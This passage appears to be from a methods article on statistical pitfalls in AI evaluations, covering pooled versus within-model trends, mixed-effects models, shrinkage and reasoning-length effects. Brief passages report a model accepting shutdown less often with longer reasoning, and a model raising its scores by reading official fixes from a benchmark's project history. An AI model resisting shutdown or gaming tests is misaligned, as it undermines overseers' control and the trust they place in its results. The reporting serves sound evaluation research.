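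Suppose a longer budget raises one model's unsafe-action rate from 20% to 50% and another's from 50% to 80%. Each model's odds multiply by 4. If testers run each model equally often at both budgets, η² is 0, and a linear analysis finds a 30-point rise whether the models are pooled or analyzed separately. But the pooled rate rises from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only 3.4. Pooling therefore shrinks the logistic effect even though both models have the same budgets and the same odds ratio. A gap between pooled and within-model coefficients in a logistic regression is not, on its own, evidence that the between-model trend differs.

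### A reversal across three language models

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, found a full reversal in real data. They studied African languages with little labelled text. A developer who needs a system for such a language can train a model on a task in another language and hope that the skill transfers, but it is hard to choose which language to train on.

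Idris and colleagues tested whether a model's internal representations could guide the choice. A model represents each sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their measure, the cosine gap, is the average similarity between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, minus the average similarity over all pairings of sentences. A large gap means the model gives translations more similar embeddings than it gives unrelated sentences. They then trained three models to find dates and the names of people, places and organisations in one language, and tested them in another. The 12 languages give 132 ordered pairs per model, or 396 in all. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

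| Model | Correlation between cosine gap and F1 | Average cosine gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | +0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | +0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | +0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| All 396 pairs | −0.18 | | |

Within each model, language pairs with a larger cosine gap transfer better, but they appear to transfer worse when the models are pooled. The pooled trend is negative because AfriBERTa has by far the largest average gap and by far the lowest average F1, which places its 132 points to the lower right of the others. A line through the three models' averages falls by about 0.06 in F1 for every 0.01 of cosine gap.

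That negative between-model trend comes entirely from AfriBERTa. AfroXLM-R has both a larger gap and a slightly higher F1 than Serengeti, so the trend between those two is mildly positive. AfriBERTa is the smallest of the three, with 126 million parameters against 278 million for Serengeti and 550 million for AfroXLM-R, and its training text covered only six of the 12 languages. Either could explain its low scores regardless of whether a large gap is good for transfer, and three models are too few to separate these explanations. The average gap also differs almost ninefold between models, which suggests that a gap of 0.01 does not mean the same thing in each.

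Even the within-model correlation does not quite match the developer's decision, which is usually a choice among 11 source languages for a fixed target. The correlation covers all 132 pairs at once, so part of it may come from some target languages being easier than others, whatever the training language. When Idris and colleagues tested the choice of source directly, the source with the largest gap was the best one for six of the 12 targets with AfriBERTa, four with Serengeti and three with AfroXLM-R. Random choice would average about one. The gap is thus a useful but unreliable guide to the source language, and a developer who used it to choose between the three models would have picked the worst one.

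### When the groups are languages

The same split applies to groupings other than models. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, August 2026) grouped results by language. It tested whether statistics computed from a model's internal representations could identify the examples worth passing from a small model to a larger one. The task was to classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The outcome was the increase in the probability assigned to the correct answer when the larger model took over. The test covered 9,000 examples, 600 in each of 15 African languages.

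Angular dispersion measures how much the directions of a sentence's token representations vary. Effective rank measures how many dimensions those representations spread across.

| Statistic | Share of variance between languages (η²) | Pooled correlation | Within-language correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 0.757 | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 0.040 | −0.009 | −0.127 |

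Within languages, effective rank has a stronger relationship than angular dispersion, but screening statistics by their pooled correlations would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank. Three quarters of the variation in angular dispersion lies between languages, so its pooled correlation mostly reflects which languages gain most from the larger model. Across the three models Ogunade examined, the between-language share of variation, averaged over three layers, was 48% to 58% for angular dispersion and 8% to 15% for effective rank.

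The formula for ordinary correlations gives a rough check on these numbers, given that 12.6% of the variance in the outcome also lies between languages. For angular dispersion, it reproduces the pooled figure if the language averages correlate at about +0.87, which is plausible. For effective rank, even a perfect correlation between the language averages would bring the pooled figure only to about −0.05, not to the −0.009 that Ogunade reports. The remaining difference probably arises because the analysis uses ranks and adjusts for the small model's confidence, the length of the text and how finely the model splits up words. For the within-language figure, Ogunade made those adjustments separately in each language, so the change from about zero to −0.127 may come as much from better adjustment as from removing differences between languages.

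Ogunade also tested whether η² predicts the size of the distortion across 27 combinations of model, layer and statistic. The correlation was +0.415, but its 95% interval ran from −0.031 to +0.737, and nearly all of it came from one of the three models. A general law was unlikely because, under the rewritten slope rule, the distortion is η² multiplied by the difference between the two slopes. A statistic with a high η² therefore has little distortion if its trends agree. Ogunade recommends publishing η² next to any pooled multilingual correlation to show how susceptible it is to distortion, but readers would also need the between-language trend to know the distortion's size and direction.

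Removing the distortion did not make the statistics useful for choosing which examples to send to the larger model. In the 11 languages where the small model beat chance, Ogunade trained a selector on these statistics and used it to send 60% of examples to the larger model. Accuracy was 53.5%, or 54.5% when the selector also used the small model's confidence, compared with 57.7% when every example went to the larger model.

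## Fitting the split when there are few models

The nine-result example used exact rates and ignored differences between tasks. Real evaluations usually record passes and failures on tasks of very different difficulty, and many cover only a few models. A mixed-effects logistic regression handles noisy results and varying task difficulty well, but it helps much less when there are few models.

### An equation for passes and failures

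The regression predicts the log-odds of a pass, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. For model *m* attempting task *i* with reasoning budget *x*, the equation is

log-odds of a pass = a + b × x̄ₘ + uₘ + (w + vₘ) × (x − x̄ₘ) − dᵢ

The between-model slope is *b* and the average within-model slope is *w*, as in the centred regression for the nine results. The baseline term uₘ is how much better or worse model *m* does than expected from its average budget. The slope term vₘ is how much the model's response to extra budget differs from the average response, and dᵢ is the difficulty of the task. The regression treats *a*, *b* and *w* as fixed numbers. It treats uₘ, vₘ and dᵢ as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the spread of each distribution.

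Suppose a model passes 50% of the time on a task of average difficulty, and each extra thousand tokens adds 0.2 to its log-odds. Two thousand more tokens raise its pass rate to 60%. On a task with a difficulty of 2, the same increase raises it from 12% to 17%. The benefit measured by a plain average over tasks therefore depends on which tasks the testers chose. The difficulty term also helps when testers give larger budgets to harder tasks, provided the same tasks appear at several budgets.

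### Why random baselines are not enough

Analysts often use a shorter equation, with a random baseline for each model and a single slope on the uncentred budget. This leaves some of the between-model trend in the slope, as in Hamaker and Grasman's simulations. In a linear regression with *n* results per model, the single slope is

(Wxx × within slope + θ × Bxx × between slope) / (Wxx + θ × Bxx), where θ = σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

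Here σ is the scatter of a model's results around its own line and τ is the standard deviation of the baselines. If the baselines do not differ, θ is 1 and the formula gives the pooled slope. As θ approaches 0, the result approaches the within slope.

In the nine-result example, Wxx is 6, Bxx is 54, and the within and between slopes are +2 and −2.67. Extending the three models' lines back to a budget of zero gives baselines of 18%, 4% and −10%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. If each rate is uncertain by 4 points, which is typical of 100 runs at a rate of 20%, θ is 0.026 and the estimated slope is +1.1, little more than half the within slope. With 1,600 runs per rate, the uncertainty falls to 1 point and the estimate rises to +1.9. Adding the models' average budgets to the regression removes this blending of the two slopes at any number of runs, or nearly removes it in a logistic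 regression.

Andrew Bell and Kelvyn Jones argued for this solution in *Explaining Fixed Effects* (2015), a paper for political scientists. They attributed the bias to using one coefficient to describe two processes. They preferred the centred form to Mundlak's because its coefficients are the two slopes themselves.

### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

Difficulty also affects what an accuracy figure means. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider set of questions like them. Evaluators often confuse the two. The US standards agency NIST published the paper in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

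The two quantities have different uncertainties. With *Q* questions and *K* runs of each,

variance of benchmark accuracy = average variance between runs of a question / (Q × K)

variance of generalized accuracy = the same amount + variance of pass rates between questions / Q

Suppose a model always solves 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions and always fails the other 100. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with a standard error of zero, because repeating the test would give the same result. A fresh set of 200 similar questions could give a different result, so its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives 3.5 points in both cases, which is correct for generalized accuracy but much too large for benchmark accuracy.

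Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). A mixed-effects regression and simple averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the regression's intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, and evaluators can partly check those assumptions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the findings, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

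The regression also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A set of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on a given question, but their pass rates varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the arguments, and extra questions would help more on the table problems. The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to the labels its question writers had assigned, which is a good reason to estimate dᵢ from results rather than take it from labels.

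Generalized accuracy extends a result to more questions but not to more models. Inferring a trend across models also requires generalizing from the models in the panel to similar ones.

### Separate slopes for separate models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a framework, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), for fitting equations of this kind. It uses hierarchical Bayesian regression. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and updates it with the data. The result is a range of values with a probability attached, which the framework can calculate even with fewer than 20 results per group.

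Luettgau and colleagues' largest example concerns reasoning effort. Four models attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, giving 11,650 observations. The equation had a baseline for each model, an effect for each of three difficulty levels, a term for each task, and a separate slope for reasoning effort for each combination of model and difficulty level. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 100%, so they also let success rates vary more than an ordinary logistic regression allows. This version predicted the data better than both a version without the extra variation and a version without reasoning effort.

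More reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every difficulty level. It helped OpenAI's o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones, an exception that a single average slope would not have shown.

The other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, ran only without reasoning. Their estimated reasoning slopes were indistinguishable from zero because the prior was centred on zero, so these estimates are not evidence that reasoning wouldn't help. The 11,650 observations therefore provide information about the reasoning slopes of only two models, far too few to estimate how these slopes vary among models in general.

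The same limitation appears in a simpler example with few subject areas instead of few models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions (a composition effect). HiBayES estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two areas, with an interval that includes both areas' scores. The interval is this wide despite over 8,000 answers because they cover only two areas, and its width depends heavily on the prior for how much areas differ.

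When groups have plenty of data, the hierarchical method changes little. Luettgau and colleagues used it to compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found the same two differences that ordinary t-tests showed, on the coding benchmark DS-1000 and the reading benchmark BoolQ.

### Where the variation in scores comes from

A mixed-effects regression can also estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where people submit openly downloadable models for testing on six benchmarks. The sources included the contributor, which is roughly the account that submitted the model; the architecture, which is the family and generation of its base model; and the deployment type, which covers differences such as chat tuning and numerical precision.

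| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | 25–79% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 3–13% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 2–10% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 0–6% |
| Combinations of these | 27% | |
| Unexplained | 15% | 6–21% |

The intervals come from a separate Bayesian fit. The benchmark share mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others for every model, so it doesn't affect rankings within a benchmark. Contributors account for about 15% of what remains. Hardy and colleagues interpret this share as the effect of unrecorded choices such as training data and tuning methods. If so, it is useful evidence for comparing training methods, though it adds noise to comparisons of architectures.

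The benchmark share has the widest interval because it is estimated from only six benchmarks, while the contributor share is estimated from 878 groups of submissions. Adding thousands of models would not narrow the benchmark share's interval much.

Model size accounts for about 40% of the variation, which overlaps with the shares in the table. The average effect of size explains only 13.5% of the variation, and the rest of the 40% comes from size having different effects in different contexts. The standard deviation of the size slope across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types was 94% of the average slope. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about one context in seven has a negative slope even though the average is clearly positive.

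Hardy and colleagues summarise this instability with a reliability index, which divides the squared average slope by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. The index is 1 if every context has the same slope, and it was 0.53 for the raw scores. They also estimated general ability from answers to individual questions, and a related index for its slope was 0.97. The two indices are not directly comparable, but size appears to predict general ability more consistently than it predicts the score on any particular benchmark.

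### More tasks cannot replace more models

Suppose the true accuracies of a panel's models lie near 50% and scatter by 5 points around a trend line. With 1,000 tasks, sampling error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. Independent sources of scatter add as squares, so the total is √(5² + 1.6²) = 5.2 points. Using 4,000 tasks halves the sampling error to 0.8 points but reduces the total only to 5.1, and adding more tasks can never bring it below 5.

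The standard error of the between-model slope is the total scatter divided by √Σ(x̄ₘ − x̄)², where the sum runs over models. Adding models, unlike adding tasks, increases this sum. The extra 3,000 tasks per model improve the slope's precision about as much as adding one typical model to a panel of 14.

Even the benefit for each model's own score may be smaller than the number of tasks suggests. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) studied four sets of attack prompts in which many prompts were close variants of one another. Standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 180 independent ones, and more variants of the same attacks would add little.

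*OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, has 6,077 questions drawn from 1,080 papers. Scores on its multiple-choice and open-ended questions correlate at 0.94 across models, but only 11 models have scores on both. Resampling the models gives a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.99. Resampling the papers instead tests whether the result depends on the choice of papers, but still uses the same 11 models.

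When the correlation is weaker, a small panel of models can show little more than its sign. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 29 models on forecasts of measles cases in 1,339 combinations of US state and season. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts 16 weeks ahead, with a correlation of −0.42 between capability and forecast quality. The 95% interval ran from −0.70 to −0.03, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

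### Resampling whole developers

Even the number of models can overstate the evidence, because models from one developer share data, methods and safety policies. A cluster bootstrap allows for this by drawing developers at random with replacement until the sample has as many developers as the original panel. It includes all of a developer's models each time it draws that developer. The analyst recalculates the slope or correlation for each of thousands of such samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% interval.

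Wang and colleagues used this method on 19 models. They compared safety scores on AgentHarm, which measures how far agents carry out harmful tasks, with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of +0.72, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when they resampled developers. The relationship is probably positive, but it could be weak or nearly perfect.

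Ignoring groups can make intervals too narrow. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) reports one comparison in which all the conversations came from five pairings of models. Resampling the pairings and then the conversations within them gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as those from treating every conversation as independent.

The method becomes unreliable with so few groups. Five developers can form only 126 different resamples, and a typical resample includes only three or four of the developers. If the five happen to resemble one another, the interval will be narrow even if other developers are very different. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports narrow intervals from five datasets and warns against treating them as a sign of a large sample.

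Rare outcomes cause a different problem in logistic regression. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 test items to check an effect on harmful compliance. The p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction. A few resamples had too little variation in compliance for the regression to estimate its standard error properly.

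A simpler check is to remove one developer at a time. Wang and colleagues did this for a correlation that had vanished when their panel grew from 7 to 18 models. The estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which of the eight developers they left out. To test forecasts, the analyst can fit the trend without one developer and then predict the results of that developer's models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) tests its predictions this way on 34 models from 10 developers.

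### Shrinkage with few groups

A mixed-effects regression does not report each model's slope exactly as the model's own data give it. It pulls the slope towards the panel average, an adjustment called shrinkage:

adjusted slope = k × model's own slope + (1 − k) × average slope, where k = ω² / (ω² + s²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the model's own slope and ω is the standard deviation of the true slopes across models. The noisier a slope is, the more shrinkage moves it. In a large panel, shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, because the most extreme slopes are usually extreme partly by chance.

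In a small panel, ω is hard to estimate because the regression has only a few slopes to work from. In the version of the nine-result example where model C becomes safer with more reasoning, the slopes in the unsafe-action rate are +2 for A, +2 for B and −2 for C, and their average is +0.67. Suppose each slope has a standard error of 2. If ω is 2, C's adjusted slope is −0.67. If ω is 1, it is +0.13, and an operator would conclude that extra reasoning makes C slightly less safe.

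Three slopes are too few to determine ω. Even with five slopes measured perfectly, the 95% interval for ω runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 times for 30 slopes. In a small panel, standard software sometimes estimates ω as exactly zero, which gives every model the same slope. A Bayesian prior avoids this, but it then largely determines the amount of shrinkage.

More complicated equations can also fail on large datasets. Hardy and colleagues tried letting baselines and slopes correlate, which raised the contributor share of variance to 12%. But the fit was singular, meaning the data were not sufficient to estimate all the variances and correlations, and they kept the simpler version for their main results.

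An evaluator should report a model's own slope, with its interval, when the decision concerns that model and there are enough runs to estimate the slope. The evaluator should also report the slopes separately when they differ in sign or when the panel has too few models to estimate ω. The evaluator can include a shrunken estimate next to each slope, stating the prior or the estimate of ω.

### What to do with five or six models

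Five models are too few to estimate their distribution well, so it is usually better to give each model its own fixed baseline and slope and to show all the slopes on one chart. Task difficulty can still be a random term, since even a small evaluation tends to have hundreds of tasks.

The slopes can then serve as the data for any general claim. With five slopes, the 95% interval for their average is the average ± 2.78 × standard deviation / √5. With a large panel, the multiplier would be 1.96 instead of 2.78. A sign test needs fewer assumptions. If each slope were equally likely to be positive or negative, six slopes would all have the same sign about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time. Both calculations treat the models as independent, so several models from one developer should count for less.

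To test the between-model trend, the analyst can plot one point per model and compare the observed correlation with those from every possible reshuffling of the scores. Five models have 120 possible orderings, so even a perfect ranking in the predicted direction has a p-value of 1/120, or 0.8%. By the standard test, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level with five models, 0.81 with six, and 0.42 with 22.

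## Testing whether longer reasoning helps or hurts a model

Studies of reasoning length often seem to contradict one another because "longer reasoning" can refer to four different comparisons. In the invented budget examples, the tester set every budget and kept the questions the same. In real evaluations, models partly determine how long they reason, and that length varies by question. A model's chain of thought, or chain, is the text it writes before its answer, and researchers usually measure its length in tokens.

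| Comparison | What stays the same | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reason longer against models that reason less | The questions | Size, training and other differences between the models |
| One model at several budgets | The model and the questions | Chance, and changes of prompt that come with the budget |
| One model's long answers against its short ones | The model and its settings | Harder questions get longer answers, and chains that go wrong may run on |
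| One chain stopped at several points | The model, the question and the reasoning so far | Chains that finish early drop out of the average |

Evaluators can decide whether to raise a model's reasoning budget by comparing its results at several budgets. To decide whether to interrupt reasoning that is already under way, they can stop a chain of thought at several points and compare the results.

Models that write more tend to score higher. *MME-Reasoning* (2025) found this across ten models on a test of logical reasoning. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that token use and accuracy rose together on six of nine benchmarks for AI agents. But the ten models in *MME-Reasoning* include ordinary chat models and models specially trained in reasoning, and that training could explain both the longer outputs and the higher scores. *Critical Thinking* (2025)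 found that accuracy peaks at longer lengths in models that reason longer, so a length that is excessive for one model may suit another.

### How difficulty distorts the comparison of long and short answers

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time when it writes 1,000 tokens and 95% of the time when it writes 2,000. On a hard question, it is correct 30% of the time with 5,000 tokens and 40% with 6,000. Accuracy rises with length on both questions, but a line fitted to all four results falls by 13 percentage points per thousand tokens. The rule for splitting a pooled slope applies here, with questions as the groups. The pooled slope mostly reflects the difference between the two questions, because that difference accounts for 94% of the variation in length.

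Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) pooled answers this way in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran reasoning models on six sets of mathematics and science problems and counted the right and wrong answers at each length. Longer answers were wrong more often, especially above 10,000 tokens. Answers close to the 32,768-token limit were almost always wrong because the models ran out of room, but the trend also held among complete answers.

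Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using length to flag answers that are probably wrong, which requires only that length and error be correlated. Cutting reasoning short because of that correlation would be a mistake. When they lowered the token limit for three models in a separate experiment, accuracy fell, particularly on problems that need long solutions.

Other researchers have removed the effect of difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models wrote more on harder questions, but that shorter answers to any given question were more likely to be right. In such data, differences in difficulty make the negative trend between length and accuracy look stronger than it is within a single question.

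When a model answers the same question several times, accuracy often rises with the length of the answer and then falls. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found this pattern by ranking ten answers to each question from shortest to longest. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found it in several models after rescaling the lengths within each problem. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. On those questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer.

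The strength of the trend also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93% to 44% in the longest group, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in its longest group was only a few points below its peak. The groups contain different mixes of problems, so some of DeepSeek-R1's fall is probably due to harder problems in the longest group.

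Even comparing a model's answers to a single question does not isolate the effect of reasoning length on accuracy. A mistake early in a chain can be a confounder, because it can make the chain longer as the model backtracks and can also lead to a wrong answer.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, controlled for difficulty differently. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on medical text, once asking for only the answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning first. With reasoning, 82 of the models had a lower average score. Difficulty cannot explain the drop, because they compared each model with itself on the same tasks.

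For four of the models, Wu and colleagues then sorted the questions by the length of the reasoning. As length increased, answer-only scores fell only slightly, but the loss from reasoning grew. For GPT-4o, the loss rose from roughly 5% to 15% of the answer-only score. Question difficulty therefore explains little of the growing loss, although early mistakes could still explain much of it.

### Reasoning length and inconsistency

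Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that typical answer. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

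Error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, can rise even when total error falls. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, total error halves from 0.40 to 0.20, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

Hägele and colleagues first sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Errors were less consistent on the questions with longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder. They then split the answers to each question at the median length, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. The longer half was still clearly less consistent, although its accuracy was about the same. The same pattern appeared on software repair tasks when they split each task's runs by the number of actions.

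The paper's main finding is that failures become more incoherent the longer models reason, but raising the reasoning budget generally had the opposite effect. On the science benchmark GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The main finding therefore applies to natural variation in reasoning length and can't be used to predict what happens when an operator raises the budget.

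### One model at several budgets

Kapoor and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning effort directly by running three Claude models with reasoning turned off and with it set to high, and OpenAI's o4-mini with reasoning set to low and to high. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, more effort produced equal or lower accuracy.

According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. This overstates the result, because the 21 of 36 runs it counts include ties. Even without ties, a 21 to 15 split would be weak evidence of harm, since 36 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 40% of the time. The high setting for the Claude models was only 4,096 tokens, so the result is a poor guide to large budgets. It does show that the positive correlation across models on six of the nine benchmarks doesn't guarantee that raising one model's effort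 will improve its accuracy.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models at several effort settings on the same tasks. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some they had solved at lower effort. On GPQA, the model Inkling solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had failed at low effort, and failed five that it had solved at low effort, for a net gain of 16.

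Models sometimes solved fewer tasks at a higher effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at its "high" setting and 73 at the next one up, where it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. Each task ran only once per setting, and if extra effort made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked another benchmark with four runs per task and found that such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance.

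A higher score can also mislead when extra effort changes how a model gets its answers. In the original version of a software benchmark, agents could find the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest effort tested. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest effort dropped from 77% to 59%, so part of the apparent benefit of effort had come from looking up answers.

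The benefit also depends on the task. In *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests models on finding software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 25% at low effort to 28% at medium and 38% at high when the model could see feedback from its attempts. Without feedback, the rates were 7%, 3% and 18%. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found a much larger gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an environment that kept changing, the model completed 10% of five-task episodes at low effort and 90% at high, with 20 episodes at each setting.

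Scores that stay flat as reasoning effort increases may only mean that the test was too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored perfectly on two programming tasks at all five effort levels, which left no room for improvement. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that, across 140 agent runs, extra effort most clearly affected resource use and improved performance on only some measures.

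### Tasks built to show harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found no decline in performance with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they built tasks to find when longer reasoning hurts performance. Their results show that it can, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

One task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Another version uses snippets of Python code as the distraction. The researchers tested both versions in two ways:

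- **Controlled:** they asked the same questions at every budget, using instructions that ranged from "don't think" to "ultrathink" or a model's own effort settings.
- **Natural:** they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

In the controlled test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with the mathematical distractions, and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the code version, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant change. In the natural test with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such fall in the controlled test, so much of the drop may come from reasoning chains that had already gone wrong before they grew long.

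On the study's logic puzzles, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy for Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 when the models chose how long to reason, but changing their reasoning budget gave mixed results. Opus 4's accuracy, for example, rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning grew longer.

In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

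Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of safety questions. On the questions about being shut down, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning increased, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Results on most other sets were flat or noisy. The paper focuses on the shutdown questions because they showed the clearest patterns, so they are not typical of the 15 sets.

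The controlled test is the stronger evidence that longer reasoning hurts a model, because the researchers set the reasoning budget and kept the questions the same. But the wording of the prompt changed with the budget, so some of the effect could come from telling a model to think hard about a trivial question rather than from the extra tokens.

### Following the same chains

In November 2026, Zhou, Rong and Lin challenged another kind of evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens used so far, averaging over the chains that are still running. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, which leaves mostly harder problems in the average, so it can fall even if no chain's answer gets worse.

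Let A(*T*) be 1 if a chain would answer correctly when stopped after *T* tokens, and 0 otherwise. Let R be the set of chains still running at *T*, and R′ the set still running at a later point *T*′. The average over unfinished chains is M(*T*), the average of A(*T*) over R. Zhou and colleagues' identity is

M(*T*′) − M(*T*) = [average of A(*T*′) − A(*T*) over R′] + [average of A(*T*) over R′ − average of A(*T*) over R]

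The first bracket is the change within the same chains. The second is the change in which chains remain, a composition effect.

Every chain in R′ was also running at *T*, so the average of A(*T*) over R′ exists. Subtracting that average from M(*T*′) gives the first bracket, and adding it to −M(*T*) gives the second. The average cancels when the brackets are added, leaving M(*T*′) − M(*T*). This proves the identity for any model and any questions, as long as at least one chain is still running at *T*′.

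The composition term also has a simpler form. If *f* is the share of chains in R that finish before *T*′, then

composition = *f* × (accuracy at *T* of the chains that remain − accuracy at *T* of the chains that finish)

The composition effect is negative whenever the chains that finish are more accurate than those that continue. Suppose seven of ten running chains hold a correct answer, and six of those seven then finish. Only one of the remaining four is correct. If one more of the four then corrects its answer, the average accuracy of unfinished chains has fallen from 70% to 50%. The four chains that continued improved by 25 points, from 25% to 50%, but the change in composition contributed 0.6 × (25 − 100) = −45 points, where 0.6 is the share of chains that finished.

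To measure both terms, Zhou and colleagues ran small reasoning models on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain, told the model to answer immediately from the copy, and scored the answer, while the original chain continued. They then added up the changes over the four intervals from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Model and test | Average over unfinished chains | Change within the same chains | Change in which chains remain |
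|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The 95% interval for the improvement within the same chains was 2.1 to 14.5 points for the 1.5B model and 12.6 to 27.9 for the 7B model. Across all 11 combinations of model and test, covering six models, chains still running improved on average, while the changing mix of chains lowered the average. The evidence is weakest for the longest budget, where the interval for the improvement was −4.4 to +21.8.

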